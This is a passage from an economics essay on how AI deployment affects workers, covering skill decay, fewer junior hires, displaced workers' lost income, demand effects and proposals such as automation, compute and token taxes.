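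In one example, a worker planning a ten-year career would give AI 14 percent of her work, while a manager who expects to stay three years would have her give it 26 percent. Under the manager's choice, her skill settles at about 75 percent of her potential instead of 86 percent.

The timing explains the disagreement. If AI does 26 percent of her work from the start, then by the same numbers her output immediately rises by 22 percent. It is still 5 percent higher after three years, falls below its old level after about five, and ends up 6 percent lower. The manager sees only the gains. The firm's long-term shareholders bear the later loss if the worker stays, and she takes the damage to her skill with her if she leaves.

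Caosun and Aral call a deployment an augmentation trap if it leaves the worker worse off over her lifetime than she would have been without AI. They count her output as her income, so the worker in the example still ends up slightly better off, because the early gains outweigh the later losses. She would be worse off if her skill were worth even a twentieth as much to her outside the job as in it, or if the firm kept most of the early gain and her next employer paid her for her remaining skill.

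Evidence is growing that workers' skills fade when they rely on AI. Caosun and Aral cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI first raised productivity and then gradually weakened their judgment, and an experiment in which programmers who delegated their coding to AI learned least. But fading skills harm the firm only as long as it needs them. If AI comes to do the whole job better than the worker could at her best, only the worker bears the loss.

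Until then the firm needs people who can take over when AI fails. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm that decides how much work to leave to people so that they keep the skill to do it. Workers also value this skill because other employers will pay for it. The firm gives up output today so that its workers can practice, but may later lose them to a rival.

### Fewer juniors, fewer experts

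The same problem is more severe for beginners. In a July 2026 article, Brookings points out that a memo that a junior analyst writes with a lot of help from AI looks the same as one written alone. Writing alone teaches the analyst to spot what a memo is missing, even though it is slower and seems wasteful.

The loss doesn't show up in payroll figures either. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) finds that the wage bill falls in every version of its model, whether or not the firm still has enough juniors to replace its experts. The loss appears years later, when the experts retire or the business changes and nobody at the firm knows how to adapt.

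Juniors have traditionally paid for their training by doing routine work for modest pay. Suppose a junior analyst costs $60,000 a year plus $10,000 of supervision, and produces memos worth $70,000. If AI can produce the memos for $20,000, the firm will keep her only if she accepts a salary of $10,000. Over two years, she would give up $100,000 in pay. If the training raised her pay by $30,000 a year for the next 20 years, it would be worth over $300,000 to her today, so she should accept. But few people can live on $10,000 a year, lenders will not lend them the difference, and minimum wage laws would usually forbid the arrangement.

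A firm cannot solve this by paying to train a young worker, because a rival could hire her as soon as she finished. Each firm therefore does best by hiring experts whom others have trained. Training too few people harms those who never get started and every firm that later needs an expert. Because the harm falls partly on others, it is a stronger reason to think that firms deploy too much AI than mismeasurement, which a firm can correct in its own interest. The size of the shortage will depend on whether AI can do today's experts' work by the time they retire.

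### Pressure from investors and lenders

A manager may also automate to impress shareholders. Fortune (2026) cites a Financial Times count of 374 S&P 500 companies that mentioned AI on earnings calls between September 2024 and 2025. Most described their use of AI as entirely positive, though broader productivity figures showed no matching gain. Investors can see headcount more easily than the savings from an AI system, so cutting staff is one way for a company to show that its AI works.

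If replacing workers with AI lowers a firm's long-run profit by $10 million but raises its market value by $50 million for a year, managers whose bonuses depend on the share price gain, while workers and people who buy shares that year lose. This mechanism is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Companies talk up AI on earnings calls, but that does not establish that investors pushed any of them to replace workers.

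Lenders can encourage excess earlier, when companies build the AI. The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that the financing of AI investment is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", making stress in one area more likely to spread. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that large technology firms will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

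The warning is about financial stability, but cheap credit can also lower the price employers pay for AI. If lenders underestimate the risk, a supplier might charge $28 an hour for a system that costs $35 including its data centers. An employer that replaces the $30 worker saves $2 an hour while society loses $11, with most of the loss falling on the worker and the supplier's creditors. Once the data centers are built, leaving them idle would not recover the money wasted on building too many. If running the system then costs only $10 an hour, society gains $14 by using it in place of the worker.

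### Block, and two companies that changed course

When Block cut nearly half its staff in February 2026, Dorsey also predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. The changes reported so far are much smaller. Firms that adopted AI in Rice and Guerrini's study slowed their hiring by less than one percentage point a year, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that US employers cited AI for roughly 55,000 of more than a million job cuts announced in 2025.

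Other companies have reversed course. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia abandoned a plan to cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank apologized to the staff and admitted it had misjudged whether it still needed the roles. Their union said calls had been rising. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents. The next year it began recruiting people for customer service again, after its chief executive said focusing too much on cost had lowered quality.

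Neither kind of case shows how much firms save by replacing workers. Block's profits may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and nobody can observe what it would have earned with its old workforce. A company may also blame AI for cuts it had planned anyway, a possibility that Rice and Guerrini raise about their own data. Reversals get more news coverage than successful replacements, which give companies less to announce. The voice bots of 2024 and 2025 were also much weaker than current ones, so the same plan might succeed today.

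Even complete company accounts would not show whether firms use more AI than is best for society. The Commonwealth Bank corrected its mistake within weeks because the mistake was expensive for the bank itself. A firm that replaces the $30 worker with a $28 system saves money, so it has no financial reason to hire her back, even if the replacement is a net loss for society.

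## What happens to displaced workers and to their spending

When a firm replaces the $30 worker with a $28 system, its accounts record the $2 saving but not what happens to her afterward. If she soon earns nearly as much elsewhere, she loses little and buys roughly what she bought before. Otherwise, she loses a lot and other firms lose some of her spending. So the harm to both workers and rival firms depends on how much of their old pay displaced workers recover.

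### How much pay people recover after a layoff

For the income replacement rate, η, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a 1993 study by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan that is still the usual starting point for research on displaced workers. The study used Pennsylvania records to follow long-serving workers who lost their jobs when their employers shrank sharply. Their earnings began to slip before the layoff, dropped steeply when it came, and were still about 25 percent lower years later. Even workers who found jobs at similar firms had large losses.

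In a 2011 study of national records, Steven Davis and Till von Wachter found that men who were let go in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings if national unemployment was below 6 percent at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. Spread over 20 years at an interest rate of 5 percent, those losses amount to pay cuts of about 11 and 22 percent.

These studies suggest a long-run η of roughly 0.75 to 0.9. The earlier example of seven firms that lay off their own customers set η at 0.3. The table reworks that example, changing only η.

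| Share of old pay that displaced workers lose | Sales the sector loses per automated task, as a share of the wage | Over-automation, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (the original example) | 0.35 | 30 |
| 25% | 0.125 | 11 |
| 11% | 0.055 | 5 |

If history is a good guide, the gap is between a sixth and a third of its size in the original example. But losses are much larger in the first year or two, so the gap would be wider during a rapid wave of layoffs. Davis and von Wachter's result also means that η varies. If many firms cut staff at once and unemployment rises, each displaced worker recovers less income, which widens the gap further.

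Workers displaced by AI could lose less or more income than the two studies suggest. They could lose less because the studies cover people with years of service, who usually have the most to lose, and count only earnings, while η also includes unemployment benefits and other transfers. They could lose more because they may find it harder to get the same kind of job elsewhere. A steelworker whose mill closed could look for a mill that was still hiring, but if AI can do a customer support agent's work at one company, it can probably do it at the others too.

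### Young people whom firms do not hire

Since generative AI arrived, the clearest change has been for people looking for their first jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. It divides occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up or do.

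Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Had the exposed occupations kept pace, they would have employed 110 young workers for every 100 they had in November 2022, instead of 89. That is a shortfall of 19 percent, up from 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

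Firms produced this gap by hiring fewer young people rather than by dismissing them. Hiring fell more in exposed occupations, while departures fell in both kinds of occupation, and at least as much in the exposed ones. The employment declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do the task for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

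This design compares occupations, so its estimates also include the effects of anything else that hurt the exposed ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues test several alternative explanations by adjusting for them. The table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, for workers aged 22 to 25.

| Adjustment | Difference in employment growth | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
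| None | −18 points | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | ±8 |
| Working from home | −15 points | ±9 |
| Share of college graduates | −9 points | ±10 |
| All three | −8 points | ±11 |

Adjusting for education halves the estimate and makes it statistically indistinguishable from zero. The market for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. Alternatively, AI may replace the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. The two groups of occupations had also diverged during the pandemic, although that gap had closed by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The pattern is weaker in national surveys than in ADP's records. Those records overrepresent large firms and may miss some of the startups that Bena and colleagues found multiplying in exposed industries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results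 descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, finds that permanent hires of young people have fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can easily do or assist with the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

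Departures have fallen too, so this does not mean 75,000 fewer jobs. A company that employs 100 people and loses 15 a year has to hire 15 to stay the same size. If only 10 leave, it hires 10, so hiring falls by a third while employment stays the same. Bergeaud and colleagues also find no significant difference in total employment between heavy users of AI and other companies. This comparison measures actual use, not just exposure, but growing companies may adopt AI sooner, which would hide job losses. In a survey of euro-area firms analyzed by the Banque de France (2026), heavier users in manufacturing and services did tend to expect faster job growth.

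Statistics Canada was more skeptical in November 2026, finding little evidence that AI explains why young Canadians are struggling to find work, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The cause could instead be a general slump in hiring, since Canada has more slack than the United States, with unemployment at 6.4 percent in November (Statistics Canada, *Labour Force Survey, November 2026*, 2026). Even if it is, AI could have a smaller additional effect in exposed jobs.

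The French Treasury considers it too early to judge AI's effect on total employment, because generative AI is recent and only a modest number of firms use it (DG Trésor, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment*, 2026). It also notes that some employers blame AI for layoffs they are making for other reasons. Insee (2026), the French statistics office, reports that over the past two years employment has turned down in the most exposed sectors, most notably computer programming, while the value that programming firms produce has kept rising in both France and the United States. Weak demand for software would have reduced both employment and value, but firms may still be correcting for hiring too many programmers during the pandemic.

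Even if AI caused the whole American gap, the lost wages would be small so far. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57 percent of them were in the exposed occupations. A shortfall of 21 jobs per 100 in those occupations is about 12 percent of the age group's jobs and at most 1.2 percent of all jobs, and these jobs pay less than average. Many of these people also found other work, since total employment in the age group fell by only 2 percent. Those who missed a first job may lose more later, because they also missed its training.

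### How lost wages return as demand

Suppose an AI system that costs $70 replaces work that cost $100 in wages, and the worker used to spend $95 of that. The firm now keeps $30 of the $100 and the AI company receives the other $70, so the effect on demand depends on what happens to these two sums.

Competition may force the firm to lower its prices by $30, which leaves its customers with $30 more to spend on other things. The AI company pays chipmakers, builders and power companies, whose employees spend their wages. Heavy investment in AI helped US manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November 2026, and construction added 8,000 (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The rest of the money goes to the owners of these companies, who tend to be rich and to spend less of each dollar.

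If customers and employees receive $60 of the $100 and spend 95 percent of it, they spend $57. If owners receive the other $40 and spend $16, total spending is $73, which is $22 less than before, and that $22 is saved instead. Demand recovers fully only if someone borrows that money and spends it, for example a company building a data center or a family buying a house. More saving tends to lower interest rates, which encourages such borrowing, and a central bank can speed this up by cutting rates.

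The economist Brian Albrecht thinks most stories about AI destroying demand leave out where the lost wages go and how prices respond. In Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026), he responds to a scenario by Citrini Research in which white-collar layoffs push unemployment to 10 percent by 2028. The scenario ends with laid-off workers cutting their spending. Albrecht replies that every dollar of output is income to somebody. If labor's share of income fell from 56 to 46 percent, as in the scenario, the difference would go to owners of capital, who would spend some of it and save the rest, and the savings would finance investment. Falling prices would also limit the drop in demand, because when a company sells fewer software licenses, its customers' costs have gone down.

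Albrecht adds that people would still have work even if AI were better at everything. If AI were 100 times better than people at coding but only 10 times better at care, using it for care would mean giving up far more coding than using a person would. People would therefore do the care, though he concedes that their wages might be lower.

The accounting argument doesn't rule out a fall in spending, because every dollar of output is also somebody's income in a recession, when there are fewer dollars of both. If owners try to save another $22 and nobody wants to borrow it, firms sell $22 less and cut production, and incomes fall until people save no more than others are willing to invest. Price cuts may also do little to support spending. The roughly 7,000 French firms in the early 2026 survey that Genre and Parpais describe expected AI to make them more productive over the next three years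 but did not expect to lower their prices significantly. Any cost savings would then go to their owners or remaining staff. However, the scenario doesn't explain why nobody would borrow, and Albrecht is right to ask for a reason.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas offer four reasons why the economy might fail to absorb the loss:

- Rich people do not buy many more everyday goods as their income grows, so owners' extra spending goes to luxuries.
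- Companies that make everyday goods cannot quickly switch to making something else.
- Interest rates may already be near zero and unable to fall further.
- Displaced workers cannot borrow their way through a loss of income that is lasting.

Spending on luxuries moves sales from one set of firms to another. It does not by itself reduce total demand, because the people who build yachts also earn wages. Society loses only while the first set's factories and staff stand idle, so slow retooling causes a real but temporary loss.

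The argument about lasting losses has better support. A worker who expects her old pay back in a year can draw on savings until then, but one who expects to earn 11 to 25 percent less permanently has to cut her spending soon. The permanence of these losses also weakens Beraja and Zorzi's case for slowing automation. Other people could still make up for her lower spending if interest rates can fall far enough to persuade them to spend more.

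### A slump or a boom, depending on interest rates

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model both cases. In their model, workers spend everything they earn, and a richer tenth of the population owns all the capital. The owners like holding wealth for its own sake, so they save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Advances in AI increase the share of tasks that capital can do. Firms automate every task they can, and capital's share of national income always equals the share of tasks it does.

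In the paper's numerical example, that share rises from 40 to 43 percent. Fornaro and Wolf first assume the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged. The next table gives the long-run results implied by the model's equations, with initial output set to 100.

| | Before AI | Real interest rate held fixed | Full employment maintained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 93 | 110 |
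| Workers' income | 60 | 53 | 63 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 40 | 47 |
| Employment | 100 | 87 | 100 |

With a fixed interest rate, owners' spending and firms' investment together stay at 40. Workers' spending adds to this and depends on the share of sales that firms pay in wages. When wages took 60 cents of each dollar of sales, that 40 supported sales of 100, but when wages take 57 cents, it supports only 93. Workers' income falls 12 percent, mostly because there are fewer jobs. Hourly pay rises slightly for those who keep their jobs.

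Individual firms still have good reason to automate. By the same equations, firms that replace workers sell about a fifth more than before, because their costs fall by 23 percent, while all the others sell 7 to 8 percent less. Like Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, Fornaro and Wolf attribute the slump to each firm ignoring the sales it takes from the others.

The result changes when the central bank adjusts interest rates to keep everyone employed. Output then rises gradually by 10 percent as firms build the equipment they need. Workers are worse off at first, because their share of income falls before productivity has risen much. They break even once output is about 5 percent higher, and end up roughly 4.5 percent better off.

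Keeping everyone employed causes inflation at first, even though better technology usually lowers costs. Firms need less labor for the tasks that AI has taken over, so they will employ everyone only if wages fall relative to prices. Employers rarely cut dollar wages, so prices have to rise instead. A central bank that won't allow this inflation has to raise interest rates early in the transition and accept some unemployment. The problem is worst for so-so automation.

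The second danger comes later. While firms are building, their demand for funds pushes up the interest rate consistent with full employment. When the building ends, owners' extra savings push that rate below where it started. If it falls below zero, the central bank cannot cut its own rate to match, and the economy gets stuck with idle workers and low investment.

This trap is more likely when interest rates start low. Fornaro and Wolf assume that bonds initially pay only 0.5 percent after inflation, and that the central bank cannot push the rate after inflation below zero. But with 2 percent inflation, a central bank that cuts its own rate to zero brings the rate after inflation to minus 2 percent, so an actual economy would have more room for cuts than the model allows. Their example also assumes that half of the new automation happens within a year, far faster than the 16 years in Beraja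 and Zorzi's account of the past. They use the fixed interest rate as a benchmark, since a central bank would be unlikely to stand by while employment fell by 13 percent. Fornaro and Wolf say they are not predicting a slump, and they suggest employment subsidies to help the central bank avoid one.

In the model, lost demand justifies slowing AI only when monetary policy can no longer keep people employed. Until then, sales elsewhere replace those lost to one firm's layoffs. Firms may still automate too much because of taxes or lost rents.

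### What the figures show at the end of 2026

If demand returns, consumer spending should grow roughly in line with output once the investment boom is over, and unemployment should stay low. If demand does not return, productivity should rise while consumption stalls, unemployment should climb, and interest rates should fall toward zero. A falling labor share cannot distinguish between these outcomes because it occurs in both.

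Labor's share has fallen. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 could become the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half (Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). Another official measure, which covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate for the self-employed, was at a record low of 52.8 percent in the second quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). Neither figure measures how much of the decline is due to AI.

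Unemployment shows no sign of a slump. It was 4.0 percent in November, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, and Rainey points out that the labor force has shrunk by 1 million in a year, so part of the improvement could come from people giving up looking for work. But the number of people outside the labor force who want a job fell by 547,000 in November, which suggests that discouragement is not widespread. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker says that with almost no net immigration, the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising. However, more than a quarter of the unemployed have been out of work for at least 27 weeks, so people who lose their jobs can take a long time to recover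 their pay.

The consumption data are harder to interpret. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas see early signs of strain in the first quarter of 2026, when business investment overtook consumer spending as the largest contributor to growth and the personal saving rate fell to 3.6 percent in March, its lowest since late 2022. But a low saving rate means households are spending more of their income, whereas the slump Fornaro and Wolf describe starts with owners who want to save more. Households may be saving less to keep up with prices, which rose by 3.7 percent over the year to November while hourly wages rose by 3 percent. They cannot do that indefinitely, so spending could weaken later.

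Interest rates are well above zero. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) describes employers struggling with elevated rates and inflation. Rates this far above zero remove one of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's four obstacles for now, but high inflation also makes a central bank reluctant to cut them.

Low unemployment, heavy investment, falling real wages and high inflation look much like the early years of the boom in Fornaro and Wolf's model. The resemblance may be a coincidence. Americans have struggled with inflation for about five years, as Xinhua notes, and most firms have used generative AI for less time than that. The end of the building boom will be a better test of the model. If unemployment then rose while interest rates were already near zero, that would be strong evidence that firms' layoffs were reducing one another's sales. If it rose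 while the central bank still had room to cut, lower interest rates would be the first remedy to try.

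## Corrective taxes and other policies

Interest rate cuts can often make up for lost demand, but the other failures need remedies that change what firms pay for AI or labor, or that change displaced workers' incomes. The table lists the main proposals, the failures they could correct, and whether each proposal would lead a firm to keep the $30 worker instead of buying the $28 system.

| Policy | Failure it could correct | Does the firm keep the worker? |
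|---|---|---|
| Lower taxes on work, higher taxes on capital | A tax code that favors machines | Yes, if her cost falls below $28 |
| Automation tax | Lost rents, borrowing limits, lost sales at other firms | Yes, if the tax is more than $2 an hour |
| Token or compute tax | The same failures, less precisely | Yes, if it adds more than $2 an hour, but it also deters AI that replaces nobody |
| Employment subsidy | Lost rents, high taxes on work | Yes, if it is more than $2 an hour |
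| Wage insurance | Borrowing limits, lost sales at other firms | No |

None of these does much about accidents, because a careless developer would pay the same tax as a careful one. Liability, testing and waiting periods are better suited to preventing them.

### Taxing AI, subsidizing work or insuring wages

An automation tax and an employment subsidy can lead firms to the same decisions but affect the government's budget very differently. In the earlier example of thirty one-hour tasks, firms automate twenty and the best number is fourteen. A $6 tax on AI in each automated task would bring the number down to fourteen and raise $84. A $6 subsidy for each hour that people work would have the same effect on automation but would cost $96, because the government would pay for all sixteen tasks done by people, including the ten that firms would have left to them anyway.

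Katz, in his comment on Acemoglu and colleagues' paper, would reduce that cost by subsidizing only the workers most at risk. He expects such a policy to look like traditional wage subsidies for less skilled workers, or training that helps them use new technology. Those programs may not suit AI, which also threatens the jobs of programmers and other graduates.

Wage insurance pays a worker part of the difference between her old pay and the pay in her new job, usually for a limited time. If the $30-an-hour worker moved to a $24 job, insurance covering half the gap would add $3 an hour, raising her income from 80 to 90 percent of her old pay. She would have less need to borrow, and other firms would lose fewer sales. By Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's formula, halving the pay that displaced workers lose also halves the optimal tax on each automated task. But the firm that replaced her would still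 save $2 an hour, so it would still have reason to replace her. Wage insurance also doesn't help graduates who never got a first job, because they have no old pay to insure.

Charging the employer would change its decision. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, classes only four of the taxes he surveys as automation taxes, including a layoff tax and a surcharge for displaced workers. But payroll records studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that firms have cut young people's jobs mostly by hiring less, which a layoff tax would not tax. It could even reduce hiring further, because employers who expect to pay for dismissing someone take fewer chances on new people. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, makes this complaint about US unemployment insurance, which tries to discourage layoffs by charging higher rates to employers who lay off more workers. He would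 weaken the link between layoffs and rates and let firms deduct more of what they spend on training.

Muresianu would also replace part of the income tax with a value-added tax, a sales tax that businesses can reclaim on their purchases. This would lower the tax on work without the need to define AI. Workers would lose some of their tax savings to higher prices.

### A robot tax that ends

Before generative AI, economists calculated rates for a robot tax mostly to reduce inequality rather than to correct firms' mistakes. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017) model firms that automate efficiently and ask whether a government that wants to help routine workers should still tax robots. They define a robot as any input that replaces routine workers and helps non-routine ones, which includes AI wherever it has those effects.

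Ideally, the government would pay only routine workers, but the tax office sees people's incomes and not their skills. Suppose it offers a generous deal to anyone who earns $40,000, which a routine worker earns in 2,000 hours at $20 an hour. A non-routine worker who makes $50 an hour could earn that in 800 hours and take the same deal, so the government has to limit its generosity. A robot tax narrows the pay gap between the two workers. If their wages became $21 and $48, the non-routine worker would need 875 hours to match the routine worker's income. The deal would tempt her less, so the government could make it more generous. The best tax balances this benefit against the output that firms lose by using too few robots.

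The reason for the tax disappears as older routine workers retire. In the model, these workers can no longer change careers, so helping them doesn't discourage anyone from learning new skills. Young people still have a choice, and generous support for routine workers would weaken their reason to train. Rebelo and colleagues therefore set the tax at 5.1 percent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 percent in the next and 0.6 percent in the one after that, and end it when the workers who chose their occupations before the policy began have retired. They estimate that the US tax system already taxed robots at 1.8 percent after the 2017 reform, so their best rate is below the existing one from 2038.

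A government would find this schedule hard to keep. By the 2040s there will be a new group of older routine workers who cannot retrain, and taxing robots again would help them. If young people expect the tax to return, fewer of them will learn other skills. The schedule also assumes that young people can tell which occupations machines will not take over, which is harder with AI than it was with factory robots. Beraja and Zorzi's tax also fades, but it does so because displaced workers eventually stop being short of cash.

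### Setting the rate from measured wages

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, calculate a robot tax rate without modeling how firms divide tasks between robots and people. They mainly need to know how much robots change wages at each point on the pay scale. As the robot tax changes, they also adjust the income tax to keep the distribution of living standards the same, so the rate doesn't depend on how much the government cares about equality. The robot tax helps by making pay more equal, which lets the government achieve the same distribution with income taxes that discourage work less.

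Suppose that cutting robot purchases by $1 billion would narrow pay gaps enough to leave the government $25 million better off and nobody worse off. The best tax on robots is then 2.5 percent. At that rate, the last $1 billion of robots is worth $1.025 billion to the firms that buy them, so giving them up would cost society the same $25 million.

Costinot and Werning use estimates of how robots affected US wages to calculate the best tax on robots. In the published version, it is between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's value, according to MIT's *Should we tax robots?* (a draft from April 2022 put it between 3.78 and 6.42 percent). The best tax on trade is only 0.03 to 0.11 percent. Chinese imports and robots had similar effects on wages, but imports are a much larger part of the economy, so each dollar of imports affected wages less.

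The same comparison helps explain why, in Costinot and Werning's simple model economy, the best tax can fall as machines improve, even though inequality rises. As robots take up a larger share of the economy, each dollar spent on them may account for less of the change in wages.

These rates are much lower than the 25 percent tax on a $24 system that would cover the $30 worker's $6 loss. The models behind the lower rates leave out most of what creates that loss, including pay above what she could earn elsewhere. However, Costinot and Werning also consider income taxes that are far from optimal, where a large tax on machines could offset some of the damage, and still find a minimal gain in welfare. Acemoglu and colleagues' 10.15 percent automation tax likewise raises welfare by only 0.09 percent.

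### A tax that can become a subsidy

Any fixed tax rate depends on a forecast of how AI will affect workers. In *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, Choi and Connell extend a leading model of automation and compare policies in two scenarios, one where AI mostly replaces workers and one where it mostly makes their work more valuable. A tax designed for the first scenario causes large losses in the second, and a policy designed for the second causes large losses in the first.

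For example, a firm might spend $28 on AI and get $30 of benefit. If the AI replaces a worker paid $30, society loses $4. If it instead makes her more productive, and the firm still gets $30 of benefit after giving her a $6 raise, society gains $8. A 25 percent tax on AI raises the price to $35, so the firm doesn't buy it in either case. The tax saves society $4 in the first case and costs it $8 in the second.

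Choi and Connell's rule taxes automation when real wages fall and subsidizes it when they rise. To put it into practice, they would first equalize taxes on capital and labor, then create a national sales tax on AI use. An independent labor market body would link the rate, which could be negative, to AI-induced unemployment or changes in real wages. Of the policies they compare, only this one improves welfare in both worlds. They argue that people who want to slow AI and people who want to speed it up should both agree to it in advance.

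Whether the rule taxes or subsidizes AI could depend on the indicator it uses. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that past automation raised the average real wage slightly but lowered it for men without a college degree. A rule based on the average would therefore have subsidized automation. In Fornaro and Wolf's slump, jobs disappear but hourly pay rises slightly, so a rule based on wages would subsidize AI, while one based on unemployment would tax it.

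The independent body would also have to separate AI's effect from that of other economic changes. Real wages fell in the year to November 2026, for example, but inflation was a problem before most firms used generative AI. A single rate would also apply to both AI that replaces a support agent and AI that helps a nurse, although the two call for opposite policies.

### Telling replacement from help

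Acemoglu and colleagues propose taxing automation only in tasks where people still have a significant advantage, rather than taxing all robots. Katz doubts that a tax office could tell those tasks from the ones that machines do far better. US tax law sorts assets by type and lifetime, and a single type, such as software, includes both programs that replace people and programs that help them. The same AI coding tool might let one company drop its junior programmers and another take on more projects. Katz also considers tying the tax to whether a firm cuts staff after investing. But a firm that cut staff because it had just lost its biggest customer would then pay as though it had automated.

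However the law defines automation, firms will relabel what they buy to avoid the tax. Zwick points to bonus depreciation, a tax break that is much simpler to enforce. Consultants began helping companies reclassify fixed parts of new buildings as short-lived equipment that qualified for it, and these consultants now have a professional society with its own code of ethics. Zwick expects an automation tax to create plenty of work for accountants.

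Acemoglu agreed that the practicality of an automation tax needed more thought. If it proves impractical, he would cut the excessive subsidy to capital and lower payroll taxes, neither of which requires a judgment about individual machines. (His paper adds that a wealth tax would be a less direct way to do this than higher corporate taxes or smaller depreciation deductions, because a wealth tax need not make capital more expensive to use.)

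Sometimes nobody can know in advance which technology should be taxed. Katz gives the example of driverless long-haul trucks, which might replace many drivers while saving little. Or they might make long-distance transport so cheap or fast that producers could sell perishable food far from home, which would create work in logistics and local delivery. A tax on the first trucks could prevent those jobs.

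### Taxing an input

A tax on tokens (the small units of text or other data that AI models process) or on computing power applies to all AI, so no one has to determine which AI replaces people. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, considers this breadth a worse flaw than the difficulty it avoids, because the tax would also raise the cost of drug discovery, fraud detection and weather forecasts. Suppose a weather service would pay up to $28 for computing that costs $25. A 25 percent tax would raise the price to $31.25, so the service would not buy it, and society would lose the $3 difference between the computing's value and its cost.

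Albrecht relies on a theorem by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, which implies that governments should avoid distorting production and redistribute afterwards. Acemoglu replied to the same argument in 2020 that the theorem is correct but needs very specific assumptions. One is that the government can tax each kind of labor separately. No income tax does this, which is why Rebelo and colleagues, and Costinot and Werning, find that a small tax on robots is better than none. Another assumption is that the prices firms pay reflect all the harm their choices cause, whereas the case for a corrective tax is based on the claim that some harm is left out.

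Albrecht also compares a compute tax to a tariff on car parts, which he says compounds through the supply chain. A token tax would probably compound less than he suggests, because the government would collect it only once on each token. The cost would reach every later stage, but it would grow only if sellers added a percentage markup.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, try to answer the objection by distinguishing AI services that people consume from AI that firms use in production. As Albrecht describes it, their token tax would exempt sales to businesses, leaving something close to an ordinary sales tax on consumer AI. That could raise money without making production more expensive. But the exemption would cover every employer that buys AI to replace workers, so the tax would not slow automation.

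The unit for an AI tax is hard to define. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asks what counts as one robot or one token. Taxing the value of tokens instead of their number avoids part of this problem, because a company cannot lower its tax by counting tokens differently. But a firm that runs AI on its own servers pays no price per token, so someone has to estimate one.

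### Where the AI and the work would go

Albrecht expects a US compute tax to push the training of new models to Canada, the Gulf states or wherever electricity is cheap. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, says in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) that taxing AI would slow it down or send it elsewhere, and that he would rather have it in the United States than in China.

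*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes a surcharge on each use of a model, charged at the point of sale. A seller would owe it wherever its data centers are, so moving servers abroad would not reduce the tax on sales to American customers.

The work itself can still move abroad. If an American bank has to pay a tax on the AI that answers its support calls, it can hire a contractor in a country without the tax, where using the same AI costs less. The United States would then lose both the tax revenue and the jobs. A tax on imported services could prevent this, but the tax office would need to know how much AI went into each service. Xavier Oberson, a Geneva tax law professor who supports taxing AI, says in Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* that an AI tax should be global.

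Katz makes the same point about goods, based on the French finding that automation raised employment only in industries that faced foreign competition. The 2020 study, by Philippe Aghion and others, found that even less skilled workers in those industries gained. A tax that saves jobs at supermarket checkouts, which face no foreign competition, might therefore reduce employment at a car plant that loses orders to foreign factories. Lower rates for industries that trade internationally would help, but AI makes it easier to buy office work from abroad, so more industries would qualify.

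### The token tax bill

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the House on August 6 with two colleagues, and the House referred it to two committees. Senator Bernie Sanders has a separate bill.

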